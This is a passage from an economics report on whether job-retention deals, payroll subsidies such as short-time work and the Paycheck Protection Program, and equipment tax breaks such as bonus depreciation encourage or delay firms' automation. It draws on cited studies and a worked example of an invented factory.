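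Donegan and colleagues mention that firms might spend public money on "labor-displacing technologies", but they did not test this. Their sales figures allow a rough check, though figures for a single site are often estimates. If machines were replacing people, sales should stay steady while employment falls. At the largest sites, sales fell by about 41%, nearly as much as employment, which looks more like shrinking plants than automation. At sites with 250 to 1,000 workers, employment fell by about 5% and sales barely changed, which is consistent with automation but also with contracting work out.

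Their data do not distinguish deals to retain a plant from deals to attract a new one. The difference matters for automation because a retained plant already has workers whom machines could replace, while a new plant can install machines before it hires anyone.

*Mediating Incentive Use* (Lester, Lowe and Freyer, 2012), an earlier study of North Carolina, reports results for retention deals separately. It matched about 270 deals to employment records and compared the sites with others in the same industries. Sites with a retention deal had about 20% more employment afterward than the comparison sites. The gain was about 28% in industries where the state also ran a sector program and 8% elsewhere.

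These industries were life sciences and advanced textiles. In life sciences, the state-funded North Carolina Biotechnology Center keeps in touch with companies, works with community colleges on technical training, and helps recruit and keep plants. The state paid about $16,600 per job in the two industries, compared with $25,400 in other industries. Lester and colleagues suggest that officials who know an industry well are better at judging which firms to back and what to offer them.

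For recruited plants, job growth could be measured only after opening. These plants added about 12 more jobs than similar new plants without incentives. The figure was 27 in the two industries with sector programs, but that estimate is based on 17 deals. In other industries it was 8, which is not clearly different from zero. Because the measure leaves out the jobs a plant opens with, a plant that opened with robots and 100 workers instead of 300 would look no worse.

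The North Carolina results may be better than the national ones because the state chose firms more carefully, or because the North Carolina study of retention deals used a looser comparison. The national study matched each site to others of similar size, and the North Carolina study did not. Firms that are already about to expand are more likely to ask for a grant, which would make the grants look effective. Lester and colleagues found little growth in the two years before the deals, but this check can't rule out plans that firms had not yet acted on.

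None of these studies counted robots or recorded which tasks machines took over. That would require each plant's yearly equipment purchases alongside its subsidy records. Governments tend to announce total jobs and total investment, and about half of American municipalities had disclosed no revenue lost to tax incentives in their annual reports, even after new accounting rules. Cheng and colleagues could study automation equipment directly in China because local governments there subsidized it by name.

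### How often an incentive changes a firm's decision

The "but for" percentage is the share of decisions that an incentive changes. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives*, Bartik reviewed 34 estimates and concluded that typical incentives change between 2% and 25% of location decisions. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, adds that many of the studies probably overestimate the share.

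If 25% of the promised jobs came because of the incentive, each of those jobs would cost $480,000, at the average of $120,000 per promised job. If 2% did, each would cost $6 million. But Bartik's range describes typical incentives, and the average incentive in Slattery's list is much larger. Slattery found that deals affect where the largest establishments go, while Evan Mast found limited effects from tax exemptions for firms moving within New York State. Politics may help explain why states so often pay for decisions that firms would have made anyway. According to Slattery and Zidar, states raised incentive spending per resident by more than 20% in half of the cases in which a governor was running for re-election, compared with a fifth of other cases.

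The "but for" share also limits how much automation the deals can cause by keeping plants open. Suppose that 100 plants with 1,000 workers each get a fixed sum for staying open, and that any plant that stays open will replace 100 workers with machines. All 100 stay, so machines replace 10,000 workers in total. If between 2 and 25 of the plants would have closed without the money, the deals caused between 200 and 2,500 of those replacements, and the rest would have happened anyway. At each plant the deals kept open, 900 people also kept jobs they would otherwise have lost.

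An investment credit can change what a firm buys even if the firm would have stayed in the state without it, but only if buying another machine earns the firm more credit. Many firms would have bought some of the machines anyway, and the credit doesn't affect those purchases. A capped credit, like Carrier's, also doesn't encourage purchases beyond the cap.

### How a headcount floor works

Many deals also require a minimum headcount, as Carrier's did. Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers and the state pays it $4 million a year for ten years if it keeps at least 800.

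A worker at the plant costs $65,000 a year, and a machine that does the same job now costs $62,000. Replacing 200 workers saves the plant $600,000 a year and doesn't affect the subsidy. Replacing one more would save another $3,000 a year but cost the plant $4 million, so it stops at 800 workers. If 50 people leave each year and the plant doesn't hire replacements, it gets down to 800 in four years without dismissing anyone.

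The state could instead pay $4,000 a year for each job, which also comes to $4 million if all 1,000 remain. Each worker would then cost the firm $61,000, less than the machine, and the plant would keep everyone. The comparison depends on how much a machine saves, though:

| Yearly saving from replacing one worker | Workers left with a floor of 800 | Workers left with $4,000 per job |
|---|---|---|
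| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $3,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| $4,500 | 800 | 0 |
| $6,000 | 0 | 0 |

The firm stays at the 800-job floor longer because going below it would lose the whole $4 million, or $5,000 for each of those jobs. If a machine saves more than $5,000 per job, the firm gives up the subsidy and automates everything. If machines save nothing, the firm would have kept all 1,000 workers without the subsidy, and the state has spent $40 million to protect jobs that were not at risk from automation.

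Real contracts often fall between the two designs. North Carolina's main grant program pays firms a percentage of the income tax withheld from new employees, for up to 12 years. The payment rises with each job, as in the second design, but the firm must also meet job-creation targets. By 2012, the state had used penalties such as clawbacks, which take back money already paid, in 14 cases where firms missed their targets. Because the program pays for new employees, it does little to stop a firm from automating the jobs it already had.

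Under either design, jobs are protected only until the payments end. If a machine still saves $3,000 a year, the plant with the job floor can replace its remaining 800 workers as soon as the ten years are over. A firm in the ninth year has good reason to wait, so its headcount can stay exactly at the floor until the contract expires and then fall sharply. A study that stops when the contract ends would miss those losses.

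## Payroll subsidies that pay firms to keep workers

Governments also subsidize payroll at any firm that meets published rules, usually during a recession. These programs can cost far more than deals with single firms. The largest American one, the Paycheck Protection Program of 2020, lent small businesses about $800 billion and forgave almost all of it. States and cities would need about 16 years to spend that much on business incentives at their usual rate.

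Whether a payroll subsidy makes a firm less likely to automate depends on whether the firm gets more subsidy for keeping one more worker. The main programs differ a lot on this.

### What triggers payment

Under short-time work, a firm with too few orders cuts its workers' hours instead of dismissing them, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Germany, France and Italy all have such schemes. Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues (2025) describe the German rules in *Short-Time Work Extensions*. The firm pays workers for the hours they work, plus a benefit worth 60% of their lost net pay, or 67% if they have children. The federal employment agency then reimburses the firm for the benefit. Normally at least a third of the staff must each lose at least 10% of their hours, and the loss must be temporary. The firm receives money for each worker on reduced hours, but none for those working a full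 week.

Britain's furlough scheme was similar. Employers could claim up to 80% of the wages of staff they sent home during the pandemic, according to *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* by HMRC, the British tax authority.

The Paycheck Protection Program offered loans of up to $10 million to firms with fewer than 500 employees. The government forgave a loan if the firm kept employment and wages close to their earlier level, according to *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022), by the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues. In practice the condition was loose. A firm could usually borrow two and a half months' payroll, and from June 2020 it could count 24 weeks of spending toward forgiveness, more than twice the loan. The government reduced that spending in proportion to the staff the firm had lost, then forgave the resulting amount up to the full loan.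 A firm whose workers all earned the same could therefore let 30% of them go and still owe nothing, so it received no extra money for keeping more workers than that.

The Employee Retention Credit, which Congress also created in 2020, did pay firms per worker. In the first three quarters of 2021 it refunded 70% of the first $10,000 of each employee's wages per quarter, up to $7,000. To qualify, a firm needed a fall in sales of more than 20% from 2019 or a government order that had suspended some of its operations. Firms with more than 500 employees could claim only for wages they paid employees for time not worked. Firms could also claim on amended tax returns long afterward, so the credit can't have led a firm that first heard of it in 2023 to keep workers in 2021. So many firms made doubtful claims that the Internal Revenue Service stopped processing new ones in September 2023.

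A hiring credit reduces a firm's taxes when the firm hires a worker, sometimes only if that person was unemployed. It pays nothing for workers the firm already has. Unless the rules also require the firm's total number of jobs to rise, it can replace a press operator with a machine, hire someone in shipping, and collect the credit.

### Cheaper workers and extra cash

A subsidy paid for each retained worker should delay automation while the payments last. In 2021 the Employee Retention Credit could refund $21,000 of a worker's wages. That would cut the annual cost of a worker at the invented factory from $65,000 to $44,000, below the $62,000 a year that the machine costs with the investment credit. When the retention credit ends, the worker costs $65,000 again and the machine is cheaper.

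Short-time work also favors workers over machines because it cuts the cost of labor in a slump. A machine costs nearly as much in a slump as in a boom, since interest continues and the machine ages even when idle. If orders fall by half in one year out of five and the state covers the whole cost of the lost hours, as Germany nearly did in 2020 and 2021, a worker costs $32,500 in the bad year and $58,500 a year on average. The machine uses less power in the bad year but still averages about $61,200 a year, so the worker costs the factory less. This comparison assumes that the firm would otherwise have kept the worker on full pay. The saving is also smaller outside a crisis, when German employers normally still pay social contributions on most of the lost earnings.

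If the firm would have kept the worker anyway, the subsidy is extra cash it can spend on anything, including machines. Whether it buys machines depends on how easily it can borrow. A firm that can borrow at 5% has already bought every machine worth having at that rate, and the extra cash doesn't change the cost of the next machine or of the worker.

A small firm might have to borrow from a bank at 12%. At that rate the $400,000 machine costs $96,000 a year with power and upkeep, so the firm keeps its $65,000 worker. Now suppose the firm has 20 workers whose jobs were never in danger and collects $420,000 in retention credits for them. If it has no expensive debt to repay and the money would otherwise earn 4% in the bank, the machine costs only $64,000 a year, so the firm uses the credits to buy it.

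The best evidence for this cash-gain channel comes from a cut in the payroll tax that Swedish employers paid for young workers, rather than from a retention subsidy. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, found that young workers' take-home wages did not rise relative to those of slightly older workers, so employers kept the money at first. Youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Firms that already had many young workers gained the most cash, and after the reform their employment, capital, sales and profits all grew. The growth appeared stronger at firms that had trouble borrowing, as the cash-gain channel predicts. But because employment grew too, much of the new equipment may have been for a larger staff. The tax cut also made each young worker cheaper, which would encourage growth even at a firm with plenty of cash.

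### Short-time work in Italy, France and Germany

Research on short-time work has mostly focused on how many jobs it saves. That number also matters for automation, because firms gain cash only from payments for jobs that were never at risk.

In Italy, a firm's access to the main short-time work scheme during the 2008–2009 recession and its aftermath depended on its industry and on whether it had more than 15 employees. *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) compares firms on either side of that size limit. Because Italian dismissal law also became stricter at 15 employees, the paper makes the same comparison in industries the scheme didn't cover. Firms that used short-time work cut hours per employee by about 40% and had a headcount higher by a similar proportion than they otherwise would have. The extra jobs disappeared soon after the support ended.

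The French evidence is more mixed. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* (Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, 2021) uses records on every French establishment in the same recession and relies on differences in how readily regions approved applications. Short-time work saved jobs at firms whose revenue had fallen sharply, and these firms recovered quickly afterward. However, much of the money went to firms that would have kept their workers without it, which raised the cost of each job saved. The paper still finds that short-time work was cheaper per job saved than wage subsidies, which makes sense because a wage subsidy pays for every hour, while short-time work pays only for the hours a firm has cut.

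Germany made its short-time work scheme much less selective in the pandemic. Employers could qualify when 10% of their staff lost hours, down from a third, and the state took over social contributions. Kagerl (2024), in *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work*, matched establishments that used the scheme to similar ones that did not, and found 3% to 4% higher employment in the year of use. The gap closed quickly once an establishment left the scheme, mainly because more workers then quit. He roughly calculates that short-time work saved up to 500,000 of the 8.75 million jobs it supported in 2020, or at most about 6%. This leaves out effects on the rest of the economy, such as the spending of people who kept their pay.

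A survey that Kagerl reports helps explain the low share. In April 2021, 85% of German establishments agreed that short-time work was useful for keeping hard-to-replace employees, and 75% agreed that it eased their finances. An employer who expects trouble replacing workers has a reason to keep them even without a subsidy.

Governments can also make the support last longer. In December 2012, Germany doubled its limit from six months to 12, almost without warning. Firms that had started short-time work before June had already used up their six months, while firms that had started after June could continue. Brinkmann and colleagues compared the two groups. After a year, workers at firms with the longer limit were 2.8 percentage points more likely to be with the same employer, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They were no more likely to have a job of any kind.

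Over four years, wages grew up to 5.9 percentage points more for workers whose firms had the longer limit. The other firms had kept their people by holding wages down, so the extra six months of subsidy went largely into pay, which leaves less cash for equipment. Higher wages could also make automation more attractive later. If wages are 70% of the $65,000 annual cost of a worker at the invented factory, a 5.9% difference comes to about $2,700 a year, nearly enough to close the gap with a $68,000 machine. Brinkmann and colleagues had balance sheets for many of the firms, but the outcomes they report are employment and wages, so these effects on investment remain conjecture.

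The result may not carry over to a severe slump, because the German economy recovered quickly after 2012. Wages are also less flexible in Italy than in Germany, so Italian firms may have had fewer ways to keep workers without the scheme.

### The cost of a job in the Paycheck Protection Program

Nearly every small American business got a Paycheck Protection loan, leaving few similar firms without one for comparison. Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata*, used the program's size limits for eligibility, which varied by industry, so a firm could be eligible while one of the same size in another industry was too large. Using records from ADP, a large payroll company, they estimated that the program raised employment at eligible firms by 2% to 5% at its peak in mid-2020 and by 0% to 3% during the rest of the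 year. That amounts to about 3.6 million jobs in mid-May and 1.4 million at the end of December.

Each job kept for a year cost between $169,000 and $258,000, or 3.4 to 5.2 times median earnings. The estimate depends mostly on firms near the size limits, which tend to be larger than most small businesses. The money may have saved more jobs at smaller firms, such as a restaurant with eight employees, which had less access to credit than a firm with 450.

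*The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* estimates that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. For each job-year saved, about $58,000 went to the worker and $110,000 to $200,000 went to business owners and their creditors, such as lenders and suppliers. This is a large cash gain, but a business whose sales had collapsed may have needed the money for rent, and an owner could also keep it.

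The program therefore did little to make workers cheaper than machines. Its condition on staff numbers lasted at most 24 weeks and allowed large cuts, while a machine lasts for years. Any sizable effect on automation probably came from the cash or from keeping firms in business. The Employee Retention Credit gave firms a stronger reason to keep each worker while it lasted, but economists have studied it much less, and late claims only gave firms cash.

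### Hiring credits and the power to take them back

American states adopted many hiring credits during and after the 2008–2009 recession. Neumark and Grijalva, in *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*, cataloged the credits' features and tested which were associated with faster job growth. The credits that seemed to work included those for hiring unemployed people, those that states could take back if a firm missed its job targets, and refundable ones, which pay out even if a firm owes little tax. This evidence is weaker than the comparisons based on size limits or a surprise reform, because states chose which credits to adopt and when.

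Other credits had no clear effect. A San Francisco Fed (2014) research summary reports that some credits raised hiring but raised employment by less or not at all. Firms were collecting money for replacing people who had left.

This changes when the state can take the money back. California's main credit, the California Competes Tax Credit, sets job targets over five years and requires the firm to keep the jobs for three more, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's *A Hiring Incentive That Works*. Firms report every year, and the state tax board can recover the credit. If the targets are for total jobs, a firm that hires one person and automates another job has made no progress toward them. The three extra years also delay when the firm can cut jobs freely, although it may wait until they are over, as with a headcount floor.

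### What subsidized firms bought

Researchers do not seem to have measured whether firms that received these subsidies bought more robots or software than similar firms that did not. *The Impact of Short-Time Work during the Great Recession*, a recent Belgian study by Bermúdez-Barrezueta, Cockx and Bijnens, estimates effects on employment and wages, as does Brinkmann and colleagues' work on Germany. Any effect on automation therefore has to be inferred from how the subsidies changed firms' costs and cash.

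The closest evidence is British. Jibril, Roper and Hart (2021), in *COVID-19, business support and SME productivity in the UK*, used surveys of small and medium-sized firms from the second half of 2020. Firms that received both furlough money and a government-guaranteed loan were 17.2 percentage points more likely than unsupported firms to plan spending on plant, machinery or premises in the next year. The loans may account for much of that, since firms can spend them directly on equipment. But firms that received only furlough money also had stronger investment plans, and the effect was larger at smaller firms, which often have the most trouble borrowing.

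Firms that already plan to invest may be more likely to seek support, so Jibril and colleagues predicted each firm's use of support from how common it was in the firm's industry and whether the firm had borrowed before. This works only if neither factor affects investment plans in any other way. Past borrowers may well invest more. Jibril and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem in a pandemic. Their investment measure also covers plans, and it counts a new building the same as a robot.

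The US Census Bureau's *Impacts of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Business Operations* reports that 10% of companies in accommodation and food services invested beyond their capital budgets, and that 6.9% replaced budgeted investments with others. These figures also can't show whether aid caused the spending or whether the equipment replaced any workers.

A simple comparison of German firms could mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that the subsidy discouraged digital investment. Christina Gathmann and colleagues found that firms that made additional digital investments during the pandemic relied less on short-time work and kept more of their regular employees on normal hours. Their explanation is that the technology reduced the need for the subsidy. They also found that the technology led to more training, so these investments were probably closer to capital deepening than to automation.

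### Workers held in declining firms

Critics say retention subsidies keep workers in firms with no future when those workers could be more productive elsewhere. If so, the subsidies could slow automation across the economy without changing any subsidized firm's plans. The Dutch firms that adopted robots grew faster than others and hired more people. Firms like these will find it harder to grow if workers stay where they are.

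There is good evidence that short-time work delays moves between firms. Brinkmann and colleagues found that more workers left German firms when the firms used up their benefits, but nearly all of the increase came from people going straight to another employer. The chance of becoming unemployed rose by less than 0.4 percentage points, and it was no higher in areas with high unemployment. Many of these workers could evidently have moved earlier. Kagerl found that in 2020 the most productive fifth of German establishments were about ten percentage points less likely to use the scheme than the least productive fifth, after adjusting for industry, size and region. He did not find this pattern in the 2008–2009 crisis, which mainly hit large exporters.

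*Employment dynamics across firms during COVID-19* (2024) used payroll records from 12 countries and found that jobs kept shifting toward more productive firms during the pandemic, though less than in 2019. It found that retention schemes protected jobs and helped firms survive without distorting this shift, and it attributes none of the slowdown to them. However, the pandemic was a temporary shock, and most of the businesses it closed had a reason to reopen.

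The objection is much stronger when the decline is lasting. Giupponi, in a summary from Bocconi University, says short-time work suits temporary shocks but can keep workers from moving to other firms when a shock persists. After German reunification, when much of East German industry was closing for good, workers who had been on short-time work did worse in the long run, though not as badly as those who had become unemployed. Workers on short-time work during the 2008–2009 crisis and the pandemic did not suffer the same harm.

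In late 2024 Germany raised the limit on short-time work from 12 months to 24, and a year later the government planned to keep the higher limit until the end of 2026. Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026) opposed the extension on behalf of the federal employment agency's research institute in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* ("tackle the transformation instead of extending short-time work"). They say short-time work prevented a steep rise in unemployment in 2009 and 2020, but argue that German industry now faces lasting pressure from energy costs and Chinese competition. Their institute forecast that industry would lose 132,000 jobs in 2025 and another 74,000 in 2026.

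They are probably right about the length of support. Jobs being lost to machines or foreign competition will not come back when demand recovers, so a longer subsidy mostly postpones the loss. Workers could use the time to retrain, but in the summer and autumn of 2020 only 5% of Germans on short-time work did any job training in their lost hours.

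## Tax breaks for equipment and software

Federal tax rules change the cost of nearly every machine an American company buys, whether or not the company has a deal with a state. The most important rule sets how quickly the company can deduct a machine's price from its taxable income. According to Curtis and colleagues, the US Treasury estimated that the 2017 version of bonus depreciation, which speeds up that deduction, would cost $285 billion from 2019 to 2028. That averages $28.5 billion a year, more than the $21 billion that states and cities spend each year on investment credits and property-tax abatements.

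### Taxes in the user cost of capital

A company deducts wages in the year it pays them. It normally has to deduct a machine's price over several years, and a deduction five years away is worth less than one today. With taxes, the formula for the yearly cost of a machine becomes:

user cost of capital = q(r + δ) × (1 − k − τz) / (1 − τ)

The first part is the formula without taxes, where q is the price, r is the interest rate and δ is the depreciation rate. In the second part, τ is the tax rate on profits, k is any investment tax credit as a share of the price, and z is today's value of the deductions the firm will get for each dollar it spends on the machine. If the firm can deduct the whole price at once, z is 1, and it falls the longer the firm has to wait.

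The numerator is the cost of a dollar of machinery after the credit and the deductions. A dollar of wages costs the firm 1 − τ after tax, so dividing by 1 − τ makes the machinery's cost comparable with wages.

In the invented factory, the $400,000 machine has a user cost of $60,000 a year before taxes, at 5% interest and 10% depreciation. Under the standard schedule for much factory equipment, the firm deducts 14% of the price in the first year, 24% in the second and the rest over the next six. At 5% interest, z is 0.884. With a 21% tax rate and no credit, the fraction is (1 − 0.21 × 0.884) / 0.79, or 1.031. The user cost rises to about $61,850, and power and upkeep bring the total to $69,850.

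With 100% bonus depreciation, z is 1 and the fraction is 0.79 / 0.79, so the tax cancels out of the formula. The machine costs $68,000 a year, $1,850 less than under the standard schedule. The worker costs $65,000, so the factory keeps the worker with or without the bonus.

Firms that borrow at higher rates save more, because waiting for deductions costs them more. At a 12% rate, bonus depreciation would save the same factory about $5,500 a year.

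Companies that borrow can also deduct the interest. If the factory borrows the full price at 5%, the interest costs it 3.95% after tax. The machine then costs $65,500 a year under the standard schedule and $63,800 with bonus depreciation. In this case, the bonus does lead the factory to replace the worker, and the machine costs $4,200 a year less than it would if profits weren't taxed.

### Bonus depreciation since 2002

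Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2002 as a recession measure. Firms could deduct 30% of the price of new equipment at once and the rest on the normal schedule. Congress raised the share to 50% in 2003, let the policy lapse after 2004 and brought it back in 2008. The tax law of December 2017 raised the share to 100% and cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. The 100% share held through 2022, then fell by 20 points a year. Congress permanently restored the 100% share in 2025 (MIT Stone Center, *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI*, 2026).

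If a firm can deduct a share b at once, z = b + z₀(1 − b), where z₀ is the value under the normal schedule. For the invented machine, with interest held at 5% and no borrowing, the changes look like this:

| Period | Corporate tax rate | Share deducted at once | Yearly cost of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 35% | None | $71,700 |
| 2012 to September 2017 | 35% | 50% | $69,900 |
| 2018 to 2022 | 21% | 100% | $68,000 |
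| 2024 | 21% | 60% | $68,700 |
| Early January 2025 | 21% | 40% | $69,100 |
| Since January 20, 2025 | 21% | 100% | $68,000 |

Since 2000, tax changes have cut the machine's yearly cost by about 5%, with the lower tax rate and the faster deduction each accounting for about half of that. When firms expect the bonus to shrink, they have a reason to buy this year what they would have bought next year. A permanent bonus should remove that reason, but it lowers the cost of every future machine.

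Bonus depreciation does less for software, because firms can normally deduct purchased software over three years. On software that costs $60,000 a year, it saves about $750. Software that a firm writes itself falls under the rules for research spending. From 2022 to 2024, firms had to spread those deductions over at least five years. The 2025 law again allowed them to deduct domestic work immediately.

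### The measured gap between labor and capital

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how heavily the United States taxes labor and capital. Their effective tax on labor is the share of what a firm pays for a worker that the worker doesn't get. It combines the 15.3% payroll tax, income tax of about 10%, and an adjustment for benefits, which they assume workers value at 65 cents on the dollar. The total is about 25.5%, or 33.5% if it includes the public benefits that people lose when they take a job.

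Their effective tax on capital is the share of an investment's return, after covering wear, that goes to tax. For equipment and software, it fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 law. When they recalculated the rates under the depreciation rules of 2000, about half of the fall disappeared, so they attribute that half to the more generous rules that followed.

The rate is so low because immediate deduction cancels the corporate tax on a machine that just covers its costs. If a corporation pays for the machine with shareholders' money, the only remaining tax is the one shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains. Partnerships and similar firms, whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits, face no tax on such a machine. If a firm borrows to buy the machine, the interest deduction can push the rate below zero.

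The two percentages apply to different amounts. In the invented factory, 25.5% of the worker's $65,000 is about $16,600 a year. The 5% applies only to the $20,000 of the machine's cost that represents interest, and adds about $1,050. At the 20% rate that applied in 2000, it would have added $5,000. The tax gap between the worker and the machine is therefore large in dollars, but most of it comes from taxes on labor, which depreciation rules don't change. The labor tax affects the firm's choice only if it raises what the firm pays. If workers bear the tax through lower take-home pay, the worker still costs the firm $65,000.

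The MIT Stone Center presents 25.5% and 5% as today's rates. Both come from the 2020 calculations, but 5% is a reasonable approximation now that firms can again deduct the full price at once.

### The dispute over the tax rates

The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors light taxes on investment, doubts that capital gets such favorable treatment. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* cites the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that the United States taxed capital more heavily than labor over the 20th century and only slightly less heavily in 2018.

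Saez and Zucman's figures cover all taxes on capital, including property taxes, estate taxes and taxes on profits from old investments. They help show who pays for the government. But for a firm deciding whether to replace a worker with a machine, the relevant tax is the one on that machine, which can be low even when total taxes on capital are high.

Watson also objects to comparing average tax rates, as an earlier brief by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo did. According to Brown, in *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'*, the brief compared an average rate of 25% on labor with 5% on capital. Watson argues that with full and immediate deduction, the tax on an investment that only breaks even is zero. This is correct for the corporate tax, but it makes the gap larger, since the rate on labor is still about 25%. Watson's underlying argument is that zero is the right rate,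 because taxing ordinary returns discourages investment and eventually lowers wages. Measuring the gap can't settle what the rate should be.

A third objection is that immediate deduction only treats machines like wages, which firms already deduct at once. In the formula, the corporate tax does fall equally on both when z is 1. But payroll tax applies only to the worker, and a firm that borrows to buy a machine can deduct the interest as well as the price.

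Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in a published comment that the method Acemoglu and colleagues use can understate the corporate tax rate. They divide tax payments by profits, but bonus depreciation postpones tax payments, so in the years after Congress introduces it, the ratio understates what firms will eventually pay. The Congressional Budget Office also reported higher rates, partly because it used the official corporate rate and partly because it left out bonus depreciation, which was then temporary. The second reason no longer applies now that the policy is permanent. These corrections would probably raise the 5% figure somewhat, but they are unlikely to bring it close to 25.5%.

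### The cost of a job in the model

Acemoglu and colleagues then put their tax rates into their model of tasks to estimate how many jobs the tax cuts created. In the model, the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01%, at a cost of $162,851 in revenue per job. Cutting labor taxes from 25.5% to 21.1% would have cost the government the same amount and raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 per job. The 2017 tax cuts raised the cost per job of capital tax cuts to $169,857.

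The job figures are model predictions of what happens when tax rates change, not counts of actual jobs. The tax rates come from tax law, tax records and national accounts. Both tax cuts create jobs in the model, but the labor-tax cut creates more because it makes workers cheaper in every task, which moves some tasks from machines back to people. The capital-tax cut helps firms expand but also moves tasks from people to machines.

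The size of the difference depends on how easily firms replace workers. The model assumes that a 10% fall in the cost of capital eventually lowers labor's share of income by about 1.25 percentage points, based on research that put the long-run elasticity of substitution between 1.2 and 1.5. Gechert and colleagues estimated 0.3 after correcting for selective publication. If 0.3 is closer to the truth, cheaper capital displaces fewer workers, and capital-tax cuts would cost less per job than the model predicts.

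The effect of these tax breaks also depends on how much more capital savers supply when their after-tax return rises. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1% increase in the share of the return savers keep raises the supply by 0.65%, based largely on how wealthy European households responded to wealth taxes. Zwick pointed to a study of bonus depreciation that estimated a response of 6% to 14%. Acemoglu answered that individual firms can attract capital easily but total saving in an economy responds much less. A larger response would mean more investment for each dollar of lost revenue, which should lower the cost per job.

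Other models produce more favorable estimates. Watson reports that, in the Tax Foundation's model, permanent bonus depreciation combined with immediate deduction of research spending would add 230,000 full-time jobs and raise output by 1.1%.

### What manufacturing plants did with the tax break

Curtis and colleagues studied how bonus depreciation affected plants. The tax break is worth most to firms that normally have to write off their equipment slowly. The Internal Revenue Service sets the write-off period mostly by what a machine is used for rather than how long it lasts. For example, the period is five years for timber-cutting equipment and seven for equipment that makes pulp and paper. Plants with similar machines therefore received tax breaks of different sizes for reasons that had little to do with their prospects.

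The study used confidential census records to follow plants that operated continuously from 1997 to 2011. It compared the third of plants in the industries that stood to gain most from the tax break with the other two-thirds. The two groups had followed similar paths before the policy began, which makes it more plausible that the tax break caused the later differences.

Investment at the favored plants rose by 15.8% relative to the others. By 2011 their capital stock was 7.8% larger and their employment 9.5% higher. The number of production workers rose by 11.5% and other staff by 8.1%. Sales were about 8% higher, but productivity did not improve. Average pay per worker fell by 2.7% because the plants hired more people who tend to earn less: younger workers, women, Black and Hispanic workers, and workers without a college education. Curtis and colleagues found no clear effect on pay after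 adjusting for these changes.

These are differences between two groups of plants in a period when American manufacturing was losing millions of jobs, so part of the gain is jobs that the favored plants didn't lose. Curtis and colleagues found similar job gains in data for whole industries, which include plants that opened or closed, so the favored plants probably didn't grow just by taking customers from others in their industry. Losses in other industries remain possible, but a related county study by Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato is some evidence against them. Counties with more exposure to the tax break had 2% higher employment and 3.3% higher investment than those with less, with no change in wages.

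The size of the response is harder to explain. The faster deductions lowered the cost of investment by only about 2.5% on average, but the favored plants behaved as if their capital had become 14.5% cheaper relative to the others'. Curtis and colleagues think this is because bonus depreciation works like an interest-free government loan, which is valuable to firms that have trouble borrowing. Other factors may have helped these industries, but controlling for several of them, including Chinese imports and the spread of robots, lowered the average employment gain only from 7.9% to 6.9%.

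The study is better evidence on equipment in general than on automation. Robots made up less than 0.3% of equipment investment worldwide in the period, according to research the paper cites. Much of the equipment the plants bought probably needed people to run it, which would make the investment capital deepening rather than automation. Job gains were larger in industries that adopted more robots, so robots did not cancel out the gains there. The data end in 2011, too early to cover modern AI software.

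Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs*, found clearer signs that machines took over tasks. They studied Section 179, a federal rule that lets smaller firms deduct the cost of equipment immediately, up to a dollar limit. States decide whether to apply the rule to their own taxes. When a state made its deduction more generous, eligible firms immediately bought more equipment and employed more skilled workers. Within two years they also employed fewer people in routine jobs, leaving total employment roughly unchanged.

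The two studies differ on production workers, many of whom do routine work, possibly because they looked at different equipment. Tuzel and Zhang used data on computers, which can take over routine office work, whereas a new press or conveyor may need an operator.

### Technology subsidies in Finland

A subsidy aimed at advanced technology should be a stricter test than a tax break for all equipment. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, studied a Finnish program that led manufacturers to invest sharply more in new technology. They tracked firms and workers, and used text analysis to match similar firms and identify the technologies they adopted. Employment rose, and the mix of skills did not change.

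Their explanation is that firms used the technology to make new types of products, rather than to make the same products with fewer people. The result may not hold for other uses of technology. A subsidy for a machine that makes a new kind of part creates new work, but a subsidy for a machine that loads a press does so only if lower costs bring in more orders. Firms that apply for technology grants may also be those with new products in mind, so a tax break available to every firm could have a different effect.

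Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026), in *Integrators*, note that in several recent studies, including those of Finland and of American bonus depreciation, firms that invested added workers without changing their skill mix. They offer another possible explanation, which is that the people whose skills best complement new machinery often work for other firms. If so, a study that looks only at the buyer misses some of the jobs a machine creates and understates the shift toward skilled work.

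### More jobs and a smaller share for labor

A tax break can raise a firm's employment while lowering labor's share of its income. Suppose a factory has 100 workers who cost $6.5 million a year and equipment that costs $3.5 million, and its sales just cover these costs. Bonus depreciation makes the equipment 3% cheaper, which saves $105,000, or 1.05% of total costs. The factory cuts its price by the same percentage. If each 1% price cut raises the number of units sold by 3.5%, the factory sells about 3.7% more units.

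Cheaper equipment also tips the decision at stations where workers and machines cost nearly the same, and switching those saves almost nothing more. The outcome depends on how many there are:

| Stations that switch to machines | Workers afterward | Payroll as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 65.7% |
| 2 | 102 | 64.4% |
| 5 | 98 | 62.4% |

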